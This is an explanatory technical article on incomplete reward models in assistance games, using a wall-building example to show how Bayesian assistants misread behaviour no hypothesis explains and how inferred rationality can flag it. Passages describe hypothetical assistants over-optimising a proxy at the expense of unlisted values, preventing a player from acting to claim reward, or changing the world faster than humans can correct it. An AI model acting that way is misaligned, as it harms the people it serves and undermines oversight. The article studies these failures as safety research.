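# Incomplete reward models in assistance games: detecting unexplained human behaviour and falling back to safe actions

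## Assistance games and the rewards an assistant can represent

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the person knows at the start. The assistant receives the same reward as the person, so it benefits from helping, but it has to work out from the person's behaviour what would help. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers who developed the framework, gave an example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. A robot watches someone get up, wash their face and fetch a coffee. If it plays the assistance game well, it makes the coffee the next morning while the person is still washing, whereas a robot that copied the routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee.

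In such a game, the assistant can only learn goals that belong to a set its designers fixed beforehand. People also care about things the designers did not think to include, and the assistant cannot infer those preferences however long it watches.

### The game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the framework to two earlier papers: Fern and colleagues wrote about "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards.) In the 2025 version the game consists of:

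- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each θ in Θ fixes one complete reward function;
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the assistant's action and θ;
- a prior, which is a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ;
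- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, θ is drawn from the prior, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players act at the same time, receive the same reward and move to a new state. An optimal pair of strategies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a different version, in which the person moves first and the robot sees the move before it responds.

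The assistant never observes θ, but it sees what the person does, and people who want different things tend to act differently. To learn about θ from the person's actions, the assistant needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given θ chooses actions.

### How the assistant learns from an action

In this example, an assistant is helping a user build a wall and has just added the top row. Its Θ has two members: "tall", under which the top row belongs there, and "low", under which it does not. The user can break a top block, add another one, or step sideways. For each θ, the table gives the worth of each action and the probability that a user would choose it under the human model described below.

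| User's action | Worth under "low" | Worth under "tall" | Probability under "low" (β = 1) | Probability under "tall" (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a top block | +1 | −1 | 67% | 9% |
| Add a block | −1 | +1 | 9% | 67% |
| Step sideways | 0 | 0 | 24% | 24% |

The assistant holds a belief b(θ), a probability for each θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the user acts:

new b(θ) = b(θ) · P(a | θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(a | θ′)

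where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. Each θ gains or loses according to how well it predicted the action. If the assistant starts at 50% for each wall and the user breaks a block, "low" rises to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), about 88%. A step sideways is equally probable under both and leaves the belief at 50%.

The probabilities in the table come from the Boltzmann-rational model, a common way to describe people who mostly choose well and sometimes do not:

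P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(a; θ))

Q(a; θ) is the value of action a for a person whose reward parameters are θ. In general, this value includes the reward that the action makes possible later, but the wall example ignores later moves and uses the numbers in the table as Q. The symbol ∝ means that the assistant divides the right-hand side by its total over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one.

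The number β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so the user's behaviour carries no information and the belief stays at the prior. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or is split evenly between the best actions if several tie. In the wall example, one broken block multiplies the odds of "low" against "tall" by exp(2β). That is a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 3, where a single broken block raises the assistant's belief in "low" from 50% to 99.8%. The formula is a convenience, and human models based purely on reward predicted real players' moves poorly in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

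### Rewards of a fixed form

Designers do not usually let θ range over every conceivable reward function. They choose a form and leave some quantities in it open, which gives a structured reward model. A simple case is a weighted sum of features:

R(s; θ) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures one thing about the state. For a robot carrying a cup of coffee, φ₁ might be the tilt of the cup and φ₂ its distance from a laptop. The assistant learns the weights θ₁ and θ₂, but the designer fixes the list of features. The weights can be any real numbers, so this Θ is infinite, but it is also very narrow, because two states with the same tilt and the same distance get the same reward whatever the weights are. The person might prefer one of those states because the robot's arm is not in front of the television, and no θ can represent that preference. In any structured model, if the person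 prefers one of two outcomes that have equal reward under every θ, the model must be missing a preference.

The same thing happens in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft building game, which has a far richer reward model. Minecraft is a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks, and in this version an assistant helps a player build a house. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. The parameter θ is the finished house, represented as a goal grid that gives the right block type for each location. The player sees the goal as a translucent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it.

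The reward counts only progress towards the goal grid. Let d(s, θ) be the edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the present state s into the goal. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block action therefore earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. This form allows on the order of 10^400 possible goal houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 goals. An assistant cannot keep a separate probability for each of so many houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the history of play as input and outputs, for each location, the probability that each block type belongs there.

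Sixteen people each built a house under several conditions and rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such helpers. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. In a recording on Laidlaw and colleagues' project website, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the rest.

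Now suppose that a player also wants to keep a clear view of the building site while working, and dislikes having a wall go up in front of their face. None of the 10^400 goals covers this. Take two states with identical blocks, where the player stands behind the wall in one and out in the open in the other. The edit distance counts blocks, so it is the same in both states for every θ. A step to the side changes no block and earns nothing under any goal. (The step can still be a means to an end, since players can only reach blocks near them, but the view itself is worth nothing.)

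This Θ can represent some preferences about views. If a player wants a permanent window, for example, the goal grid can include a gap at that spot. But Θ can't represent a preference for a view from wherever the player is standing, or for a gap that lasts only until the work is done. The figure of 10^400 counts only the possible goal grids, so it doesn't indicate how many other things a player might care about.

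The blocked view is a hypothetical example. Laidlaw and colleagues mention no participant who complained of one, and their measurements were unlikely to reveal such a preference. They assigned each participant a house and counted the place and break actions needed to build it, so the goal behind the score was in Θ by design. The study does show that an assistant can cope with a huge number of represented goals.

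In the full wall example, the user wants a tall wall and also wants to see past it. Θ still contains only "tall" and "low", so the table has no column for this user. The user might break one top block to look through the gap, or step sideways to look around the end. The assistant will wrongly score the broken block as evidence for "low" and will learn nothing from the sideways step.

### The assumption that the true reward lies in Θ

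None of this would matter if the person's real reward were always in Θ, as formal work on learning rewards commonly assumes. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), for example, assumes that the person's reward parameters θ_H satisfy θ_H ∈ Θ. The agent there learns by asking a person which of two behaviours is better, and the method allows for false answers, whether they come from slips, misjudgement or deliberate attack. This protects against bad evidence about a reward in the set, which is a different problem from a reward outside it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) lets the human communicate the complete reward function to the assistant after a delay, but that function must still be one of the R_θ already in the set.

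Two theory papers from July 2026 also work with a given Θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that both players know the prior over goals, and their example has two candidate shapes for a small structure of blocks. They leave out actions that would be very improbable under both shapes, such as placing a block far from the others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round, but every preference comes from a finite list of N. Its main result bounds how far the two players can fall short of a fixed fraction (1 − 1/e, about 63%) of the reward the best pair of strategies would have achieved. The human strategy in each pair is a rule that assigns an action to each listed preference, so the guarantee covers only those N preferences.

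This is a fair simplification for papers about how to compute or learn good strategies, and it is hard to see how they could do without it. Bayes' rule needs a probability P(a | θ) for every hypothesis it compares, and nobody can write one down for a preference that nobody has thought of. As a result, the belief always adds up to 100% over the members of Θ, and the hypothesis "none of these" stays at zero whatever the user does.

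### Omitted preferences, wrong priors and wrong human models

An assistant can also misjudge a person whose reward is in Θ, for example because its prior is wrong. At one point in the block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the first shape calls for a block at the side, while the second allows a block either at the side or on top. The user places one at the side. For a very large β, that action has probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second, so a robot with prior belief b in the first shape updates it to 2b / (1 + b), which is below one half if b is below one third. A robot that assumes the user is working alone then builds the second shape whatever the user does, even when the user wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the error by having the robot treat the user's moves as deliberate signals. In a longer task, repeated actions can be enough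 to correct the prior. If the wall-building assistant starts with 5% on "low" and the user wants a low wall, then at β = 1 one broken block raises "low" to 28%, and a second raises it to 74%.

The human model can also be wrong, even if Θ and the prior are both fine. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) paired assistants with simulated people who were still learning which options gave the most reward. Some followed an "ε-greedy" rule, usually taking the option that looked best so far and occasionally taking one at random. Only an assistant that modelled this rule correctly helped them. Assistants that ignored learning altogether did worse than no assistance in almost every case. In the wall example, the equivalent would be a user who often presses the wrong key, paired with an assistant that assumes β = 3 and treats each slip as near-proof of what the user wants.

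Further evidence can correct a wrong prior but not an omitted preference, because then there is no correct θ for the evidence to favour. If the user wants a tall wall and a view, and keeps breaking blocks and stepping aside, the assistant's belief will only move back and forth between "tall" and "low". Researchers call a model misspecified when it contains no correct description of the person's reward or behaviour. That covers omitted preferences and wrong human models, but not a prior that gives the truth too little weight. A single broken block is consistent with all three problems, because the user may want a low wall that the assistant thought unlikely, may have pressed the wrong key, or may want to see out.

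## What an assistant does when a preference is missing

Leaving a preference out of the reward model can cause harm in two ways. First, the assistant can misread the person's behaviour, because it has to explain every action with a reward it can represent. In the wall example, it might see the user open a gap in the top row and wrongly conclude that the user wants a low wall. Second, the assistant can correctly infer the preferences its model includes and then damage something the model leaves out. It might correctly infer that the user wants a tall wall, then build it right in front of the user and block their view.

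### What the assistant infers from a broken block

In the wall example, the user wants both height and a view, and the assistant initially assigns 50% probability to each of "tall" and "low". Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2, the user breaks a top block with probability 0.867 if "low" is true and 0.016 if "tall" is true. The user breaks one block to look through the gap, which multiplies the odds of "low" by exp(2β) = exp(4), about 55, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.982.

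Breaking another top block gives the assistant a reward of +1 if the user wants a low wall and −1 if the user wants a tall one, so the expected reward is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. Doing nothing gives 0, so the assistant breaks the block. By the same arithmetic it breaks the rest of the row, which the user wanted and now has to rebuild.

If the user makes several gaps before the assistant reaches the wall, the odds of "low" rise to about 3,000 to 1 after two gaps, 160,000 to 1 after three and 9 million to 1 after four. The user made all four gaps because of the view.

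Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant was right to remove more blocks after a correction, because the player's goal was in Θ. But an assistant that learns this quickly from a real correction will learn the wrong goal just as quickly when a player removes a block to look through the gap and Θ doesn't include that goal.

Their assistant trained with a human model that combined planning towards the goal with a network imitating 18 recorded games, rather than with the formula above. Such a model could learn that players sometimes break blocks they want to keep. If it put the probability of a broken top block under "tall" at 5% instead of 1.6%, one break would raise the probability of "low" to 94.5%, and four breaks would bring the odds in favour of "low" to about 90,000 to 1. The assistant would still mistakenly settle on "low", but more slowly than with the formula.

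### Why more data does not help

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses in Θ only with one another. Suppose a sideways step had a probability of one in a million under both "tall" and "low". Seeing that step would not change the assistant's belief, even though its model makes the step almost impossible, because the two equal probabilities cancel.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where this leads in the long run. He proved that, under certain conditions, the belief of a learner with an incorrect model still ends up inside a particular set of parameter values, which may contain more than one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, derives the result for a finite Θ and independent observations. The surviving hypotheses are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

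D(θ) = Σ f\*(a) · ln( f\*(a) / f_θ(a) )

Here f\*(a) is how often the person really takes action a, f_θ(a) is how often they would take it under θ, and the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is zero if θ predicts every frequency correctly, and it grows as θ makes common actions look rare. After t observations, the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are roughly

prior odds × exp( t · (D(B) − D(A)) )

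so even a tiny difference between two wrong hypotheses turns into certainty if t is large enough. In an example from the notes, a signal appears two thirds of the time, but the learner considers only the frequencies 4/5 and 1/2. The divergences are 0.049 and 0.057. After a thousand observations the odds in favour of 4/5 are around 2,700 to 1, and the learner is almost certain of a wrong number.

The same happens at the wall. Suppose the user breaks a top block 40% of the time, steps sideways 50% of the time and puts a block back 10% of the time. At β = 2, the divergence is 0.6 for "low" and 1.8 for "tall". In a typical run of twenty actions (eight breaks, ten sideways steps, two replacements), the odds of "low" reach about 26 billion to 1. The same twenty actions are about 160,000 times less probable under "low" than under the user's true frequencies. The assistant can't calculate that 160,000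 figure because it has no accurate description of the user to compare "low" with.

The belief may never settle if two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Berk gave an example, and the wall provides another. If the user breaks and replaces blocks equally often, each break multiplies the odds of "low" by 55 and each replacement divides them by 55. When the two come in random order, the assistant will alternate between being nearly sure of "low" and nearly sure of "tall" for as long as the game lasts. Where θ varies continuously, whole lines of hypotheses can tie. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that the belief then favours those with many neighbours that explain the data almost as well. Which hypotheses these are depends on the shape of the model, so the favoured one need not be the one that serves the person best.

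The assumption of independent observations fits an assistance game poorly, because the assistant's actions change what the person does next. Once the top row is gone, the user can see again and starts putting blocks back, which is evidence for "tall". The assistant then rebuilds the row, which blocks the view, so the user breaks another block. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to learners whose actions shape their data, even if their behaviour never stabilises. Their beliefs still concentrate near the model's best fit given the actions they have been taking.

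The game can also settle on an outcome the user doesn't want. If the user gives up and accepts a low wall, everything they do afterwards may fit the hypothesis "low" well, so the assistant has no reason to change the row again. Economists call such an outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner acts optimally given its belief and no other hypothesis in its model fits the resulting data better.

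### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

Suppose the assistant's reward is right about everything it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much an optimiser can damage the things its reward leaves out. In their model, a human gives a robot one fixed reward, the proxy, and the robot pursues it. The model has no θ and no belief.

In this model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes. The human's true utility U rises with every attribute, while the proxy counts only J of them (J < L) and rises with each of those. The possible states are those that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on one limited resource, and lowering one makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the state gradually, raising the proxy towards its highest possible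 value.

Their example is a service that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and the service starts out with high diversity and well-being. In the table, revenue and engagement start at 1 and are raised together, while diversity and well-being start at 7.

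| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility, because revenue and engagement were too low. Past the halfway point, every further gain in the proxy lowers true utility, and the last 1% of the proxy lowers it by about 12%. The robot can use only the proxy column, where the values increase from the top of the table to the bottom.

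Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above it, the robot could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute a little further. Their main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with true utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Under this assumption, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given u, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Roughly, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

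The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the possible states with utility at least u, which exists by compactness. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute there frees resources to raise a listed one. If the floor is low enough, the resulting state is possible, and its proxy value is higher than that of any possible state with utility at least u. A robot that keeps increasing the proxy must therefore eventually push utility below u.

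The loss in the recommender example stops at 14.14 because the square of diversity counts against capacity, so negative diversity would use capacity instead of freeing it. The loss can be unlimited if two attributes, p and q, can go negative and are constrained only by p + q ≤ 10. Let U = −exp(−p) − exp(−q), and let the proxy count only p. U is highest when p and q are both 5, where it is about −0.01. With the full 10 still allocated, U falls to about −1 at q = 0, −148 at q = −5 and −22,000 at q = −10.

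### When an omission does little harm

The theorem needs several conditions, and in many ordinary tasks at least one of them fails.

For some omitted attributes, even the worst outcome is tolerable. A player's view can't get worse than completely blocked, and a few steps to the side will restore it. An assistant that blocks the view by building a correct wall does the player very little harm, much less than one that tears down a row because it misread a gap. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues keep the reward in every round between 0 and 1, which limits how bad any single round of their game can be.

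A proxy's total reward can also have an upper limit. In the Minecraft game, the undiscounted rewards add up to the total fall in edit distance, which can't exceed the starting distance. Once the house is finished, the assistant can't gain more reward by sacrificing anything else. Discounting weakens this protection a little, because an assistant that gets more reward for finishing early has a reason to sacrifice the player's view for speed.

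Competition for resources also matters. The robot has no reason to reduce an omitted attribute that doesn't draw on anything the proxy needs, and some omitted attributes improve along with the listed ones. But competition isn't always easy to foresee. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training an assistant only on the reward from its own actions, not the player's. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from acting in order to take those actions itself. A house needs a limited number of blocks, so each block the player places leaves one fewer for the assistant to place.

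Compactness fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate. With U = p + q and the same budget of 10, true utility stays at 10 however many units move from q to p. But with U = p + 2q, each unit moved lowers true utility by 1, and the loss has no limit if q has no floor. If the designer had listed q and omitted p, units would move from p to q instead, and each would raise true utility by 1. So a failure of compactness guarantees only that some incomplete proxy is harmless, and it may not be the one the designer chose.

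Finally, the robot may stop before it has maximised the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting an optimiser's power for this purpose. In the recommender example, the right place to stop is a proxy value of 10, but stopping there requires someone to know that 10 is the right value.

A small error in the reward can cause large harm. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward for the real goal and a small one, in one case a twentieth as large, for a state that is only a means to it. Going on to the goal commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in the means state and never goes on to the goal.

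The person can also limit the harm from wrong inferences if they know what the assistant can represent. In the game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, the human can work out what the robot will believe after each move. A wall-builder who could do this would step sideways to look, because that leaves the assistant's belief unchanged. But most users of a real assistant don't know what its Θ contains.

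### Two remedies in theory

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider making the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, then the two are equal in every state the robot can still reach, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is difficult because the robot has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed for it. Practical versions penalise change in general, and they belong with methods for cautious planning.

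The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, but this guarantees nothing on its own. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the human can react, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, for a utility gain of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the listed ones.

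If the robot is efficient, the human can choose the proxy by sensitivity, which is the rise in true utility from an attribute divided by the rise in C, the resource it uses. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, any nearby state that improves the proxy also improves true utility. The human lets the robot run for a short time, recalculates the sensitivities and sends a new proxy. In the recommender example, an attribute with value x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). Revenue and engagement each start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes with about 0.07, so the designers' proxy was right at first. The four sensitivities are equal when each attribute reaches 5, and the human should stop at that point.

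Neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best possible state, but a combination of the two converges to it if U is concave and C is convex. At each step, the human lists only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot holds the rest constant.

The interactive remedy requires that the robot not change the world faster than the human can respond or interfere with the human's ability to send a new proxy. The human also has to know how much they care about every attribute, including those left out of the current proxy. This last requirement fits a designer who knows what matters but can't write it all down at once, but not one who never thought of the view. In an assistance game with a fixed Θ, the user also has no way to send a new kind of reward, because the assistant interprets whatever they do as evidence about the θs it already has.

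### Why uncertainty over θ does not protect the person

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which has no uncertainty about its proxy, an assistant in an assistance game is uncertain about θ. Supporters of assistance games count this as a safety advantage because it gives the assistant a reason to learn more before it acts.

This works for disagreements inside Θ. When the assistant holds "tall" and "low" at 50% each, breaking a top block has an expected reward of zero, and the assistant does better to wait and watch. But "tall" and "low" agree about the lower rows. Suppose the next block in one of those rows would go right in front of the user's eyes. Placing it earns +1 under either hypothesis, so its expected reward is

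b · 1 + (1 − b) · 1 = 1

for any belief b in "low". The assistant places the block with complete assurance, however unsure it is about the height of the wall. Asking the user about the height would make no difference to this action either.

The argument holds for any Θ. An uncertain assistant maximises an average of the rewards R(s; θ), weighted by its belief. If none of these rewards depends on the view, the average doesn't either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to this average, because an average of proxies that all rise with the same J attributes is also a proxy that rises with them. A more pessimistic assistant might plan for whichever θ gives the lowest reward. If Θ is finite, the lowest reward also rises with the same J attributes and ignores all the others, so this assistant protects the omitted attributes no better.

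Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, wrote that robot learning methods that track uncertainty treat a person's input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but distance to the table isn't among the robot's features. One earlier method they describe estimates the robot's uncertainty about each feature, then plans motions that rely on features with low uncertainty and avoid the others. The robot can't avoid a missing feature this way, because it has no uncertainty estimate for that feature.

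Some recent work uses uncertainty as a stand-in for error in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the error is bounded by a function of measured uncertainty. Its method measures how far several value-estimating networks disagree and how much people's ratings of the same action in the same state vary. If all the networks learn from a reward that ignores the view, they can agree perfectly on the value of a wall that blocks it. The variation in ratings might catch some omissions. If the recorded state doesn't include where the player is standing, people may rate the same entry differently depending on what they could see. But the paper treats such differences as noise around the proxy reward, and an omission that affects all ratings alike wouldn't produce any variation.

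### Would a broader prior cover the gap?

The problem may be that Θ was too small, in which case a prior broad enough to include the person's real reward would fix it. Berk's result supports this, because the assistant's belief converges to the true θ when the model is correct.

The wall example can include a third hypothesis, "tall with a view", under which breaking a top block and stepping sideways are each worth +1 while the wall is in the way, and adding a block is worth −1. At β = 2, this hypothesis gives each of the first two actions a probability of 0.495. If all three hypotheses start equally likely, one broken block followed by one sideways step puts "tall with a view" at 70%, "low" at 29% and "tall" below 1%. Most of the increase for "tall with a view" comes from the sideways step, which didn't help distinguish the original two hypotheses.

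Including more hypotheses gives each one a smaller initial probability. If "tall with a view" begins at 1% and the user keeps alternating between the two actions, it becomes more probable than "low" only at the tenth action. After the second, "low" still has a probability of 94%, so an assistant that acts on its belief will have started on the row long before the tenth.

The reply also assumes that the broad set contains the missing preference. Even a very large set can lack it, as the 10^400 goal houses of the Minecraft game showed, and so can an infinite one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) covers models that no finite list of parameters can describe. If the truth lies at some distance from everything in such a model, the belief stays inside the model and never reaches the truth. Bobu and colleagues also say that a more complex set of objectives is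 not a sufficient answer, and that recomputing the set as data come in risks fitting it too closely to the latest observations.

This objection also has a philosophical version. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin's claim that some human values, such as liberty and equality, can't be ranked on a single scale. If Berlin is right, even a prior over every possible utility function leaves something out, because a utility function puts all outcomes on one scale. Many philosophers and economists would dispute Berlin's claim, and the wall example doesn't depend on it, because a view and a row of blocks are easy enough to trade off. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, and a building assistant is such a tool.

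Still, a broad prior can reduce the harm even if it doesn't include the person's exact reward. If Θ includes a reward close to the person's own, the assistant may settle on that reward, and its mistakes will then often be small. How reliably this happens also depends on the human model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, so a perfect Θ would not be enough. In the paper's experiments, though, the error in the reward shrank as the human model came closer to how people really behaved, across several environments and kinds of human bias.

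## Detecting behaviour that no represented reward explains

A broader Θ may still not contain the user's preference, but the assistant can watch for signs that it is missing. If the user's behaviour is improbable under every θ, something in the model is probably wrong. The assistant can't detect this from its ordinary belief over Θ, which only compares the θs with one another, so it needs a separate measure of whether any θ fits the behaviour well.

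*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a robot can become certain of a goal that explains the person's behaviour badly. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot, and the robot helps by guessing where the person wants to go. The researchers programmed a simulated arm with two possible goals, then gave it a path that led straight to a third. The arm's belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, because the path fitted that goal badly but the other even worse. A robot that helped in proportion to its belief would have taken full control and headed for the wrong place. A measure of fit, calculated separately for each known goal, stayed low enough throughout that the person would have kept control.

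Some recent systems still use the belief alone. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) gives the robot more autonomy as its belief over a finite list of goals becomes more concentrated, as the belief did in Zurek and colleagues' example. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot reasoning over a list of likely goals must first ensure the person's goal is on the list, and its method revises the list as the situation changes.

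### A joint belief over θ and β

Bobu and colleagues measure fit with β, the number in the Boltzmann-rational model that sets how closely choices follow value. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it along with θ, and the inferred value is called the robot's situational confidence. If the person's reward is in the model, their actions should look fairly good under some θ, and a high β will predict them well. If the person is acting on an omitted preference, their actions will look poor under every θ, and a low β will predict them better because it makes all actions almost equally likely.

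The method has four steps:

1. The assistant starts with a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of a θ and a β.
2. When the user takes action a, the assistant calculates P(a | θ, β) for every combination.
3. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

   new b(θ, β) = b(θ, β) · P(a | θ, β) / Σ b(θ′, β′) · P(a | θ′, β′)

4. For each θ, it finds the β that is most probable given that θ. If this β is below a threshold ε for every θ in Θ, the assistant raises a flag.

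A single θ that explains the behaviour well is enough to prevent the flag. If "low" has a high β and "tall" has a low one, the assistant has learned that the user wants a low wall.

In the wall example, suppose the user steps sideways four times to see past the wall. Let β be either 0 or 2, with all four combinations of θ and β equally likely at the start. A sideways step is worth 0 under both "tall" and "low". At β = 2, the step has probability 0.117 under either θ, because the model assigns most of the probability to breaking or adding blocks. At β = 0, all three actions have probability 1/3. Each step therefore multiplies the odds of β = 0 by 0.333 / 0.117, or about 2.84.

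| Sideways steps so far | Probability of "low" | Probability of β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.985 |

As before, the belief over θ doesn't change, but the assistant now has strong evidence that neither value of θ explains the user's behaviour.

With any ε between 0 and 2, the rule as written raises the flag after the first step, because β = 0 is already the more probable value. One sideways step is weak evidence, so a designer might also require β = 0 to reach some minimum probability. With a minimum of 95%, the rule would raise the flag after the third step.

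β = 0 describes a user who acts at random, which this user doesn't. Even a random user would step sideways four times in a row only once in 81 tries. β = 0 fits better only because β = 2 fits even worse, and the assistant can't infer from it that the user wants to see.

Inferring β also changes what the assistant learns about θ. In the previous section, twenty actions (eight breaks, ten sideways steps and two replacements) brought the odds of "low" to about 26 billion to 1 at a fixed β of 2. If β can be either 0 or 2, the same actions are about 7,200 times more probable at β = 0 than under "low" at β = 2, and the belief in "low" stays almost exactly 50%. If β can also take values in between, the best β is about 0.47 for "low" and 0 for "tall". The assistant then leans towards "low", but far less strongly than at a fixed β of 2, and a threshold of 1 still produces a flag.

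### Making β comparable between rewards

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Boltzmann-rational model's predictions depend only on β multiplied by the weights. For example, weights of (3, 4) with β = 1 give the same predicted behaviour as weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5. If the weights could have any size, the assistant could describe the same person as having a β of 1 or 5, so comparing β with a threshold would be meaningless.

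Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. The direction of θ then represents how much each feature matters relative to the others, and β represents how strongly the behaviour follows these weights. The wall example doesn't need this step because the worth of each action is already fixed at +1, 0 or −1.

Bobu and colleagues' robot used three features, a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Turning the model's scores into probabilities requires adding up the scores of every possible arm movement, so they used a sample of 1,500 movements instead. They generated the sample by optimising for randomly chosen weights, and acknowledge that no theory justifies this choice. They suggest setting ε with a few simulated demonstrations for the task at hand, since only the relative size of β matters.

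Other researchers interpret β, or the same kind of behaviour, differently. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits β to how noisily a person gives feedback, so a low value there indicates careless feedback, not a poor reward model. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* attributes conflicting answers to the person's errors. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot has a complete list of goals and interprets a departure from the expected goal as a switch to another. A flag from Bobu and colleagues' rule therefore shows that the reward model fits the behaviour poorly, and an omitted preference is only one possible cause.

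### A faster estimate for physical corrections

People also teach robots by pushing them while they work. The robot then has to respond during the push, and updating a joint belief over a large grid takes too long. Bobu and colleagues developed a quicker method based on effort. If someone pushes an arm to change a feature the robot knows about, they should do it fairly efficiently. If most of their effort doesn't help change any known feature, they were probably trying to change something the robot doesn't know about.

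The robot first measures the push u and bends its planned path in that direction, to estimate the path the person wants. It calculates the features of the bent path, such as its distance from the table. Then it searches for u\*, the weakest push that would have produced the same features, and estimates β as

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much the model assumes people dislike effort.

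The formula comes from an assumption about how people make corrections: they first decide which features the path should have, then choose a push that achieves them. All pushes that produce the same features earn the same reward under any θ, so θ drops out and only the effort matters. The probability of the push, after an approximation, is proportional to

β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

and β̂ is the value of β that makes this as large as possible.

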